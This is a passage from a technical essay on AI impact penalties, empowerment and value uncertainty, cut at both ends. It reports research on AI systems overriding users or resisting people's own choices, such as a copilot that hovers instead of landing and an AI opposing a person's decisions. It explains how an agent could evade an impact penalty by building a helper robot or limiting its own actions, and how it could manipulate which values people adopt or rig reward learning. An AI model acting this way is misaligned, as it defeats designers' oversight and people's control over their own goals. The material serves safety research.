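These results are encouraging, given that the penalty contained no information about green cells. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents mainly in the environments where the agents had trained. When every episode used a new environment, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below PPO's. The penalty also limits side effects only in the finished policy, so an agent can still do damage while it learns. If the penalty's weight was too high, the agent stopped moving.

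More recent work often keeps the form of the penalty but drops attainable utility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts the weight λ after each observed failure. This avoids computing the best policy for every auxiliary goal or guessing the right weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact the fourth of five ranked objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. For a single round of interaction, its penalty is the change in the auxiliary utilities the agent expects, given its beliefs about the state, rather than in those it could attain.

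### Building a second agent

AUP limits what one particular agent could attain. Stuart Armstrong argued in a series of posts in February 2020 that the agent can get around this by building another agent. *Appendix* gives the example of a robot that wants a blue button pressed at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along it contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on. To keep the robot from gaining this power, its designers add an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

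The penalty works at first. Moving towards a teleporter raises the attainable reward for the red button and moving away lowers it, so the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter. The penalty fails if the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. Building doesn't change the first robot's distance from a teleporter, so the penalty stays at 0. The first robot then does nothing forever, which the stepwise baseline never penalises, while the second enters a teleporter and presses the blue button.

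Better comparisons make the trick harder. Armstrong (2020) concedes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that the second robot is never completely free if the penalty's predictions assume that the first robot will do nothing. The first robot really is doing nothing, so the second can't tell the predicted future from the actual one and has to behave well in both. Under the inaction baseline, the second robot must also keep the first one's attainable utility close to what it would have been if neither had acted. The second robot can become powerful but can't use that power to change the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty now limits what actually happens instead of what the agent could do, which is a weaker limit.

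Even without a second robot, an agent can evade a penalty on its future options by restricting its own future actions. If the penalty counts only gains, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk past a forbidden button without being penalized, because it can no longer step on the button.

The objection is weaker against a penalty on losses under the inaction baseline. Such a penalty requires the agent to keep its abilities, either directly or through a helper that obeys it, so the agent can't use a helper to become weaker than the penalty allows. In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong therefore judges that the objection undermines the aim of AUP, which was to keep the agent from becoming powerful, much more than the aim of relative reachability, which was to keep states within reach.

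With many auxiliary rewards, this evasion would require the second robot to keep many quantities steady at once. Armstrong expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to manage this, or at least to reduce the penalty. The gridworld experiments didn't test this evasion, because their agents couldn't build helpers. Nayebi's guarantees cover agents that create other agents, but they rely on all five ranked objectives, not just the impact penalty.

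In the AXRP interview, Turner suggested penalising large increases in the agent's ability to pursue its main goal. This penalty would be harder to evade with a helper that presses the blue button, because the helper makes the main goal easier to achieve. But the penalty would no longer protect a vase unrelated to the main goal. Turner had also come to doubt that any penalty of this kind could cleanly prevent power-seeking.

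### Random goals and what people value

The usual explanation for why keeping random goals attainable would protect things people care about is that the abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. An agent that has been destroyed can't pursue any goal, and a faster one can pursue most goals better. Turner had only this intuition in 2019 and developed the theorems about POWER partly to explain it. The experiments support it to some extent. In Options, five random reward functions were enough to protect the crate, far fewer than one would expect to need if protection depended on drawing a useful one by chance. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward was enough, but four or eight did worse, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain.

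The goals can't be about arbitrary features of the world, however. Filan pointed out that people care about the temperature and pressure of the air in a room but not about the position of each molecule. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should be about the same kinds of things as a useful goal, such as objects. Relative reachability has a similar problem, because it gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. In both cases, someone has to tell the agent which differences matter, but not which outcomes are good.

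A harder problem is that the penalties protect only the agent's abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of AUP and a related method. Suppose a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the only key. The owner can't get at anything inside, but the robot still can, so its attainable utilities hardly change.

Turner argued that a robot's abilities are also its owner's as long as the owner can redirect it. An owner who can tell the robot to open the cupboard has lost little. Turner chose to measure the robot's abilities largely because a designer knows which actions the robot can take, while a person's are much harder to specify. But the argument assumes that the robot will obey, and that what it can achieve is a good guide to what its owner can enjoy. Turner pointed out, for example, that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person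 can.

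## Empowerment and attainable utility compared under uncertainty about values

Somebody has to decide how to score the options an agent protects, whether they are its own or its owner's. Scoring them by the number of reachable states, by empowerment or by average attainable utility can lead to different choices, even in a very small example.

### Two devices

Suppose a person will use one of two devices once, and the result will be x, y or z. Device A has one button for x and one for y, and it never fails. Device B has a button for each of the three outcomes, but each button works only with probability p. When a button fails, it delivers one of the other two outcomes with equal probability.

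The count is 2 for A and 3 for B, whatever p is. A's empowerment is 1 bit. B's buttons differ only in their targets, so pressing them equally often conveys the most information, and B's empowerment is

E(B) = log₂ 3 − [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] − (1 − p)

The bracketed expression is the uncertainty about whether the button worked, given which button the person pressed. The last term is the further bit of uncertainty, after a failure, about which wrong outcome occurred.

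For attainable utility, suppose each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the person knows all three numbers before choosing a button. With A, the better of two outcomes averages 2/3. With B, the person aims for the best of three, which averages 3/4. A failure brings one of the other two, which average 1/2 and 1/4, or 3/8 between them. B is therefore worth

p × 3/4 + (1 − p) × 3/8 = 0.375 + 0.375p

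| Device | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Expected best utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| B, p = 0.7 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.638 |
| B, p = 0.8 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.675 |
| B, p = 0.9 | 3 | 1.02 | 0.713 |

The count always favours B. Attainable utility favours B once p exceeds 7/9 (about 0.78), but empowerment favours A until p reaches about 0.896.

Failures don't change the count, but they reduce attainable utility in proportion to their rate. A perfect B is worth 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a device with random results, and a 10% failure rate removes 15% of that advantage. The same failure rate removes 36% of B's empowerment, because a few failures cast some doubt on every result, including the correct ones.

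So is it better to switch at 0.78 or at 0.896? That depends on how much the person minds getting their second choice. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, and that the three are equally likely to be in any order. A person with A gets the best outcome two times in three and otherwise the middle one, which is worth 2/3 + m/3. B is worth p + (1 − p)m/2. B is therefore better when

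p > (4 − m)/(6 − 3m)

If the middle outcome is as bad as the worst (m = 0), the person should switch to B at p = 2/3. If it is halfway between the others, as it is on average for uniform random utilities, the threshold is 7/9. If it is as good as the best, B is never better, because the person only needs to avoid the worst outcome, and A always allows that. Empowerment has the same threshold as a person for whom m is about 0.82, but nothing in its definition suggests that people value the middle outcome that highly.

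### When nobody needs to know the values

Sometimes one device is at least as good as another whatever the person wants. Suppose device C has a hundred buttons, each of which gives x with a different probability and otherwise gives y. Someone who owns A can imitate any of these buttons by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between A's two buttons, so C offers nothing that A doesn't.

Each button on a device gives a lottery over outcomes. One device can imitate another if mixtures of its lotteries match every lottery the other offers. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, studied this relation for communication channels. A decoder designed for one channel works at least as well on any channel that can imitate the first.

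Nasser proved that this is the case exactly when the device does at least as well in every game of the following kind. A player sees which of several payoff functions applies, chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on the outcome. The best average payoff in such a game is average attainable utility, with payoff functions in place of utility functions. Both halves of the result have short arguments:

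1. Suppose A can imitate another device. For any utility function, A's owner can copy whatever the other device's owner would do and get the same expected utility. A's average is therefore at least as high, whatever the distribution over utility functions.
2. Suppose the other device offers a lottery that no mixture of A's can match. The mixtures of A's lotteries form a convex set, and this lottery lies outside it, so a flat surface separates the two. The surface corresponds to a utility function under which the lottery is better than anything A offers. A distribution that puts all its weight on that function favours the other device.

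Nasser proved the second half by a longer route, through the minimax theorem of game theory.

If A can imitate another device C, A also has at least as much empowerment as C. When a person uses A to imitate C, any information about which of C's buttons they have in mind must pass through A's buttons to reach the outcome, so it can't exceed A's capacity. A can also produce every outcome that C can, so all three measures rank A at least as high as C.

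A and B are harder to compare because neither can do everything the other can unless p is 1. B can't deliver x with certainty, and A can't deliver z at all. A person who cares only about getting z should choose B even at p = 0.4, and one who cares only about avoiding z should choose A even at p = 0.99. Choosing between A and B therefore requires an assumption about which of these people is more likely to be pressing the buttons.

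### How empowerment settles the remaining cases

Attainable utility makes that assumption explicit in its distribution over utility functions, whereas empowerment uses a fixed geometric rule. The rule depends on relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), D(P‖Q), which here measures how far a lottery P is from a reference lottery Q. The Arimoto–Blahut algorithm uses the same quantity to measure how distinctive an action's results are.

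If we measure distance by relative entropy, capacity is the distance from Q to the furthest lottery on offer, with Q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. It is therefore the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the lotteries. For A, the centre of the ball gives x and y probability 1/2 each, and both of A's lotteries are 1 bit away from it. For B, the centre gives each outcome probability 1/3. At p = 0.8, B's three lotteries are each 0.66 bits from the centre, so B has the smaller ball.

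The radius depends only on the furthest lotteries, so a useful option nearer the centre may add nothing to it. Suppose a machine has three buttons:

| Button | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Right | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The smallest ball around the left and right lotteries has a radius of 0.67 bits, and the middle lottery is only 0.20 bits from its centre. Removing the middle button would therefore leave empowerment unchanged, and it wouldn't change the reachable-state count either. But the best chance of getting z would fall from 20% to 5%, so average attainable utility would fall as long as the distribution gives some weight to people who mainly want z.

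### A theorem about unknown rewards

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses the same ball to show that maximising mutual information can prepare an agent for a reward function it doesn't yet know. The agent first learns a set of skills without any reward, by maximising the mutual information between the choice of skill and the states it visits. It then receives a reward function and adapts to it.

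A policy can be described by the share of time that the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected reward is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by these shares. If each policy's shares are treated as the coordinates of a point, the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners. Every reward function has a best policy at one of the corners, and each corner is best for at least one reward function.

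The agent starts from some achievable distribution and pays a cost of

(best achievable reward − reward after adapting) + D(adapted distribution‖starting distribution)

The difference in rewards is the regret. The relative entropy stands for the effort of changing behaviour. Whatever the reward function, the agent adapts in the way that minimises the total. The theorem identifies the start with the lowest cost when an opponent picks the worst reward function:

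1. The best adaptation multiplies the starting probability of each state by e to the power of its reward, then rescales.
2. The opponent does most damage by picking an achievable distribution far from the start and rewarding each state by the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Moving to that distribution is then the best adaptation, and the cost is the relative entropy between it and the start.
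3. The agent should therefore start where the furthest achievable distribution is as close as possible. That is the centre of the smallest ball, and the worst-case cost is its radius, which equals the maximum mutual information.

The best start is also the average of the distributions that the learned skills produce, weighted by how often the agent uses each skill. An agent that maximises mutual information therefore finds this start.

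The theorem compares starting points within a single environment, so it doesn't prove that agents with more empowerment have less regret. Between environments, a larger radius means a higher worst-case cost, because the agent may have to change its behaviour more. A robot stuck in the ditch has a capacity of 0 and a worst-case cost of 0, because it can only do one thing. Regret is measured against the best the agent could have done in the same place, so an agent can have low regret in a bad place.

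The theorem also has demanding conditions. Rewards can depend only on the state, and one unit of relative entropy must count as much as one unit of reward. The agent has to adapt by directly changing its distribution over states, as if it already knew how every change to its policy would affect how often it visits each state. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that such an agent won't learn every useful skill. Except in special cases, it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the solid can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. With ten states and four actions, the agent learns at most 10 skills, but the solid can have up to 1,048,576 corners. Some of the missing skills are like the middle button, which is the best choice for certain goals but too close to the centre to affect the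 radius. An agent that just picks the best of its learned skills will do badly on many tasks.

In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call the adaptation procedure in the 2021 theorem impractical because most practical methods start from one of the learned skills rather than from their average. They instead measure how far the best behaviour for a task can be from the nearest learned skill. Maximising mutual information doesn't guarantee that this distance is small, because several sets of skills can achieve the same maximum and some of these sets contain near-duplicates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues propose objectives that favour well-separated skills, and an algorithm that in theory finds every corner.

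*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a theorem about average reward instead of the worst case. It concerns a person who works with an AI assistant, and it uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the actions the person actually takes and later states, added up over time with discounting. For a discount rate close enough to 1, the theorem gives

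average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.718 and β describes how consistently the person picks better actions. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states on average and that the person can eventually reach any state. As printed, the assumption about rewards makes all of them negative when the discount rate is close to 1. The inequality can't hold in that case, so the scaling must contain a slip. Even a corrected lower bound wouldn't show that the situation with more empowerment is better. At p = 0.8, B has less empowerment than A but a higher expected utility.

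### Options are worth keeping only if values will be learned

So far, the person has known what they wanted before pressing a button. If they never find out, A and B are equally good, since every outcome has an expected utility of 1/2.

Suppose two utility functions are equally likely to be the right one:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Utility function 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

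An agent can either take z now or keep both x and y open. If it will later identify the right utility function with probability q, keeping x and y open has an expected value of 10q, which beats the certain 6 from z only if q is above 0.6. For an agent that will learn nothing, q is 0.5 and the expected value is 5, so it should take z.

Empowerment is 1 bit with x and y open and 0 bits after settling for z, whatever q is. Average attainable utility doesn't depend on q either, because it assumes that the agent will certainly learn the right utility function. It is 10 with x and y open and 6 after settling for z. At q = 0.55, an agent that maximised either measure would make the wrong choice.

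The correct calculation includes the evidence that the agent expects to see. For each possible piece of evidence, it finds the option with the highest expected utility given that evidence, and then averages over the evidence:

value of a set of options = Σ P(evidence) × max of the average utility given the evidence, over the options

This equals average attainable utility when the evidence is conclusive, and the value of the option with the highest average utility when there is no evidence. If waiting for the evidence reduces utility by 1, q has to exceed 0.7 before x and y are worth keeping open. If the agent can keep all three options open without losing any utility, it should, since it can still choose z if the evidence turns out to be weak.

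Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, apply this reasoning to robots that work while still learning what people want. A household robot should be able to bake a cake before it learns how its owner wants the walls painted, as long as it does nothing irreversible to the walls. They therefore change the penalty in attainable utility preservation. It now counts only losses, averaged over the reward functions that might be right, and applies when the robot chooses an action instead of being part of the reward it plans for. The robot can then begin a plan with large effects, but stop and ask before the step that would close off an important option.

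With x, y and z all open, choosing z would lose 4 points under either utility function, so the penalty is 4 times its weight. Choosing x would lose nothing under function 1 and 10 points under function 2, for an average of 5. These penalties don't depend on q either. A designer who expects the robot to learn little should give the penalty a low weight, or the robot will wait for information it is unlikely to get.

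### The proposal to weight goals by probability

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* starts from the same distinction between fixed and resolving uncertainty. If uncertainty about values never changes, an agent should simply maximise the weighted average of the possible utility functions. If people will know more later, it would be foolish to lock in an outcome just because its average is decent. The proposed measure of people's empowerment is

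Σ p(U) × (expected utility according to U if people try to maximise U)

where p(U) is the probability that people will eventually choose the utility function U. It has the same form as Kreps's sum over future tastes and, like policy-relative POWER, it uses what people would actually achieve when they tried. It also gives a near miss some credit if the result is almost as good.

The paper illustrates the idea with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. In the paper's modified version, each box has to reach a target of its own colour, and the game hides the colour of some boxes for the first two steps. A small agent trained by reinforcement learning stopped in front of such a box and waited for the colour to appear before pushing. The demonstration is modest, since the wait was short and the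 paper reports no success rates. It suggests that an agent may not need a separate objective for keeping options open if its training includes cases where information arrives later.

The comparison with counting options comes from a Sokoban puzzle that the researcher played by hand. A helper has five steps to push a box into either a large room or a corridor before a person has to finish the job alone. The person could put the box in 8 places in the large room and only 2 or 3 in the corridor. But the targets are in the corridor, and the person could never get the box there from the large room. A helper that counted options would choose the large room and make the person's goal impossible. Sokoban has no randomness, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options and would lead to the same mistake, with 3 bits for the room and at most 1.58 for the corridor.

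Attainable utility avoids the mistake only if the distribution favours the corridor. If each position's utility were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of the large room's 8 places would average 0.89 and the best of the corridor's 3 only 0.75, so the helper would again push the box into the large room. If instead exactly one position matters, the corridor is the better choice when the chance that it contains that position exceeds one half, however many places the large room has. The helper therefore needs some knowledge of what people want from boxes, which the example provides by marking the targets.

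### Who sets the distribution?

The paper does not say who should choose the final utility function, or how, and calls this omission uncomfortable. For now, it recommends a very diverse set of utility functions with fairly even weights. Willing people or groups could submit their own, written as computer programs that read agreed public data and return a number for how good the world is.

A broad distribution is sensible, but whether it protects the corridor depends on what it covers. Equal weights over the goals that people submit would probably protect it, because people who play Sokoban care about targets, but equal weights over every possible assignment of utilities to positions would not.

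Submitted goals also need a common scale. If one person's numbers run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, the second person's goals will dominate the sum. Rescaling everyone's numbers to run from 0 to 1 fixes that, but people still have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who values x at 1 and both y and z at 0.9 loses only 0.1 if x disappears. If they report y and z as worth 0, the loss counts as 1, and the agent will protect x ten times as strongly. The paper predicts that people will misreport their goals strategically and suggests penalizing this, but doesn't explain how.

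Krasheninnikov and colleagues look at a smaller version of the problem, in which an agent has two sources of information about one person and the sources conflict. Their example is an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice:

| Price | Duration |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours |
| $2 | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours |
| $9 | 1 hour |

Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. If the assistant considers only that she might care solely about time or solely about price, it will expect her to want the $9 flight or the $1 flight. But if a dollar and an hour matter equally to her, the $2 flight is best, and if an hour matters twice as much as a dollar, the $6 flight is best. The assistant's distribution over her preferences should therefore include the trade-offs in between, and it should ask Alice before it books.

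However, an agent that takes every reward function seriously will find that almost any action destroys something of value, and it may do nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also want the distribution to be informative. If both sources agree that dishes need soap, the robot should use soap without asking. But if both sources are wrong in the same way, a distribution based on their agreement will exclude the truth. No distribution avoids this trade-off between breadth and informativeness, and the right balance depends on how reliable the sources are and how burdensome it is to ask.

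### Influence over which values people choose

A measure that depends on the values people eventually choose gives an agent a reason to influence the choice. Suppose the two utility functions in the example describe what a person may come to want. An honest agent keeps both x and y available and helps the person find out which function is right. If this works nine times in ten, the agent's expected score is 9. A manipulative agent persuades the person to adopt function 1, delivers x and scores 10.

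Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse such cases mathematically. In their main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent advises. The child chooses which parent to ask. Being a banker scores 10 and being a doctor scores 1, each by its own reward function. What the child's choice can affect depends on how the parents would answer:

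- If the mother would certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get either reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.
- If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice still determines the result, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

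Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child would normally ask the father, who will say "doctor", but can give up 5 points to ask the mother, who will say "banker". Asking the mother reduces the banker score from 10 to 5 and the doctor score from 1 to −4, so it is worse under both reward functions. The child asks her anyway, because 5 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

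Keeping the average fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and it will be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps them. A safe process has to be uninfluenceable, which means the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

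The proposed remedy is to define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy. For example, the child might be bound by what the mother would have said, even after asking the father. For the manipulative agent, this means scoring x by the utility function the person would have reached without the persuasion. If each function was equally likely, delivering x is worth 5, less than the honest agent's 9.

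It is hard to find out what people would have wanted. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* considers using a world without the AI as the standard, but doubts that anyone could consult it. That standard would also be strange if the AI had given people true and useful information that changed their minds. Good advice and manipulation can both change what a person chooses, and the formal condition doesn't distinguish between them, so somebody still has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

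The paper also suggests limiting how fast the distribution over utility functions can change, for example to some number of bits per year. Moving from even odds between two functions to certainty about one takes 1 bit, measured by relative entropy, so with a limit of 1 bit per year, a patient manipulator could make that change in a year. The same limit would stop the agent from acting promptly on an honest discovery, such as when a person tries both options and clearly prefers one.

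A further objection is that an AI able to predict people's final choice would have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to keep their options open. It could deliver x at once. The paper replies that the only way to learn the result of moral deliberation may be to let it happen. It also suggests writing into the utility functions that people should bring about good outcomes themselves. This second reply seems safer because it doesn't rely on people being unpredictable.

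A person's empowerment, measured as channel capacity, doesn't depend on what the person wants, so an agent that maximises it gains nothing by changing their wishes. An average of attainable utility has the same advantage if its distribution over goals is fixed in advance, but fixing the distribution also prevents the agent from learning which goals are right.

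## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

An AI can increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that this is nearly enough to make a powerful AI safe. Jacob Cannell posted the essay on the online forum LessWrong, where other users raised detailed objections. The argument runs as follows:

1. Having more options helps with most long-term goals. Someone who hopes to write novels and someone who hopes to open a bakery both benefit from health, savings and knowledge.
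2. A person's empowerment is therefore a good stand-in for the long-term part of their utility, whatever that utility turns out to be.
3. So an AI can serve people's long-term interests by maximising their empowerment, and it doesn't need a detailed model of their values.

Cannell's second step is the claim that, as the planner becomes more patient and the discount rate approaches 1, the plan that maximises a person's power converges on the plan that maximises their true utility, for a wide class of utility functions. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are much weaker. They show that most goals favour the action that leads to more options. But a robot at a fork with three parking bays still has to enter one eventually, and its power drops when it does.

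Cannell also claims that maximising empowerment is equivalent to maximising average utility under complete uncertainty about future values. The two devices in the previous section are a counterexample. With a success rate of 0.8, device B was better on average for random utilities, but device A had more empowerment.

For the third step, Cannell argues that any powerful AI will need to predict people's behaviour and estimate its own empowerment, so substituting a person's empowerment for its own is a small change. Cannell acknowledges that an AI that aims to empower people would begin by gathering power for itself, as a selfish AI would, so people could hardly tell the two apart by their words or actions. He hopes to distinguish them by testing AIs in sealed simulations and inspecting their internals.

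Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that an AI would learn a concept of empowerment that works in unfamiliar situations. He has a concept of empowerment himself, but has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He would rather have researchers write down a formula and teach it to the AI directly. Cannell replied that empowerment was always meant to be the AI's built-in objective, so the AI wouldn't have to learn it from examples.

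But channel capacity can overstate what people can actually do. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by this measure that money is practically yours, even though you could never find the sequence. Another commenter imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a machine that encrypts their keystrokes and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every keystroke would matter, so the person would have enormous empowerment but couldn't aim for any particular outcome. Cannell had raised the cryptocurrency problem in the essay and proposed counting only what a realistic model of the agent could compute. That seems right, but it requires the same account of limited reasoning that the Rubik's cube example required.

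### Power that nobody spends

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an AI whose only goal is to make people powerful would give no weight to what they do with the power. It would even oppose their using it, because using power often depletes it. Cannell accepted that the AI would favour conserving power, but replied that a sufficiently patient person would too.

A small example shows the limits of this reply. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year, delaying spending by a year multiplies its value by 0.97, and enjoyment is proportional to the amount spent. Each year of waiting then multiplies the value of the savings by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02. Waiting another year is always better, but a person who always waits never enjoys anything. A patient person and an AI that maximises their empowerment would agree to keep saving every year until the person wanted to start spending. They would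 disagree at that point, and all the value comes from the spending.

Steiner also expected the AI to change what people want. People with very different values could all end up wanting power for its own sake, with no trace of their original values. A person's empowerment at a given moment doesn't depend on their wishes, but their wishes affect what they do next and so how empowered they are later. An AI that maximises total empowerment over time therefore has a reason to change those wishes, for example by making someone who likes to spend money prefer to save it.

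Cannell answered first that the AI has to preserve a person's identity, or it would be empowering somebody else, and second that a superhuman AI could earn wealth for people more easily than it could retrain them to earn it. Steiner replied that the first answer only adds a constraint, so the AI would look for the most power-hungry version of a person that still counts as the same person. The second answer doesn't remove the incentive either, because an AI can earn the wealth and also discourage people from spending it.

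The essay describes the values that differ most from empowerment as those most likely to drift anyway as humanity changes. Byrnes added that these values decide whether the far future is worth having, so it matters how they drift. Byrnes also denied that fun and freedom from suffering are only means to empowerment. Evolution may have given people a taste for fun because fun tends to make them more capable, but people want it for its own sake.

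### Wants, commitments and refusals

Cannell concedes the objection about short-term wants, which is why his title includes the word "almost". An AI that maximises your empowerment would always prefer that you keep $100 rather than spend it on a good meal. Cannell proposes that the AI learn people's short-term wants from their behaviour, which should be easier than learning their long-term values, and use empowerment for the rest.

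One commenter pointed out that it is hard to decide where the long term begins. If the AI looks only a short way ahead, it will neglect the person's future, and if it looks too far ahead, it will never let them spend anything. Combining the two objectives also requires deciding how much a good meal is worth relative to future options, which depends on the person's values.

Maximising a person's empowerment can conflict with their long-term goals as well as their short-term wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) mentions a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places. Raising a child is a long-term goal that consists partly of giving up other options, so an AI that maximises empowerment wouldn't rate it more highly if it gave more weight to the future. Cannell argues that many apparent losses are really exchanges. A submarine trip, for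 example, costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell friends. That is true of some choices, but if we count every worthwhile sacrifice as a gain in some other kind of empowerment, the theory becomes unfalsifiable.

The hardest cases concern people who would use their options to harm themselves or to die. Dead people have no empowerment, so an AI with this objective would always oppose suicide. A commenter, JenniferRM, imagined someone who decides after 500 years of a full life that they have lived long enough. Cannell replied that the AI's resistance counts in its favour, and gave the example of Bob, who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray strikes his brain. Bob would have wanted an AI to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably accept a treatment that ended his suffering and let him live.

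This is a good argument for protecting people in a crisis that will pass. But empowerment does not measure suffering or a person's reasons, so the AI would object just as strongly to a dying patient's considered refusal of further treatment. It would also object, less strongly, to smoking and mountaineering. JenniferRM's wider complaint was that if people have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they may validly want, they have already lost control of it.

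### Helpers for game players and pilots

Researchers had proposed empowerment for assistants well before Cannell's essay. In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton designed video game companions guided by a combination of the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment and the companion's influence on the player. A year later, Salge and Polani adapted the idea to robots in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, replacing the third quantity with the person's influence on the robot. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. The three quantities roughly correspond to these duties, but nobody has to define "harm" or "obey" in words.

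These proposals were largely conceptual. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested an assistant with real people, which they believed nobody had done before with empowerment. They gave the assistant the reward

R = R(task) + c × E(person)

where the first term covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

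Du and colleagues began with a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant estimated the person's empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements. They compared this assistant with one that tried to infer the person's goal from their movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
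|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and neither of them moved again. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move the block, because the person has more room without it. But the empowerment-maximising assistant was slower, so the better choice depends on how likely the goal-inference assistant is to have the right goal on its list of possible goals.

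The study with people used Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's commands. It didn't know where the flags were, but it earned reward during training whenever the craft landed between them. One version of the copilot also earned a small bonus for empowerment.

Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so Du and colleagues had the copilot simulate 10 random flights from each state and measure the variance of the final positions instead. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Two possible landing spots ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while ten spots in a row, one metre apart, have a lower variance of 8.25 but a higher empowerment of 3.32 bits. Variance also rises with random disturbances, so the method assumes that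 the noise is about the same everywhere.

Twenty people flew 50 times with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady the craft without being instructed to, and participants agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the craft, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

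When the researchers raised the weight of the bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. One of Cannell's critics cited this as evidence that empowerment is unsafe to maximise, because the goal of the game is to land. Cannell replied that the game is too short to test the argument, and that landing would be the most empowering action if the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of life ahead. Under those conditions the copilot would stop hovering, but only because landing would lead to more options, so the reply doesn't help a pilot whose last goal is the landing itself.

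### Learning from what people do

AvE simulates random behaviour, so it measures what a person could bring about by acting at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers and colleagues instead use effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. The calculation uses a later state, reached after a random delay. The delay continues at each step with probability γ, so it is usually short but sometimes long.

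The assistant estimates this quantity much as Song and colleagues did for language-model agents, by comparing a network that sees the person's action with one that doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates

log [P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation)]

and the assistant receives this as its reward. If the person ends up in a cell that their first move made four times as likely, the reward for that move is 2 bits. The average of these rewards is the mutual information, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy.

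Using the person's real behaviour means that ways to suffer add nothing to the score if the person never chooses them, no matter how many there are. But options the person values having and hasn't used also add nothing. Another drawback is that a person whose next move is completely predictable has an effective empowerment of 0 at that step, however much difference the move makes.

The theorem from the previous section, which puts a lower bound on the person's average reward, is meant to show that this quantity is worth maximising. The main steps of the proof are:

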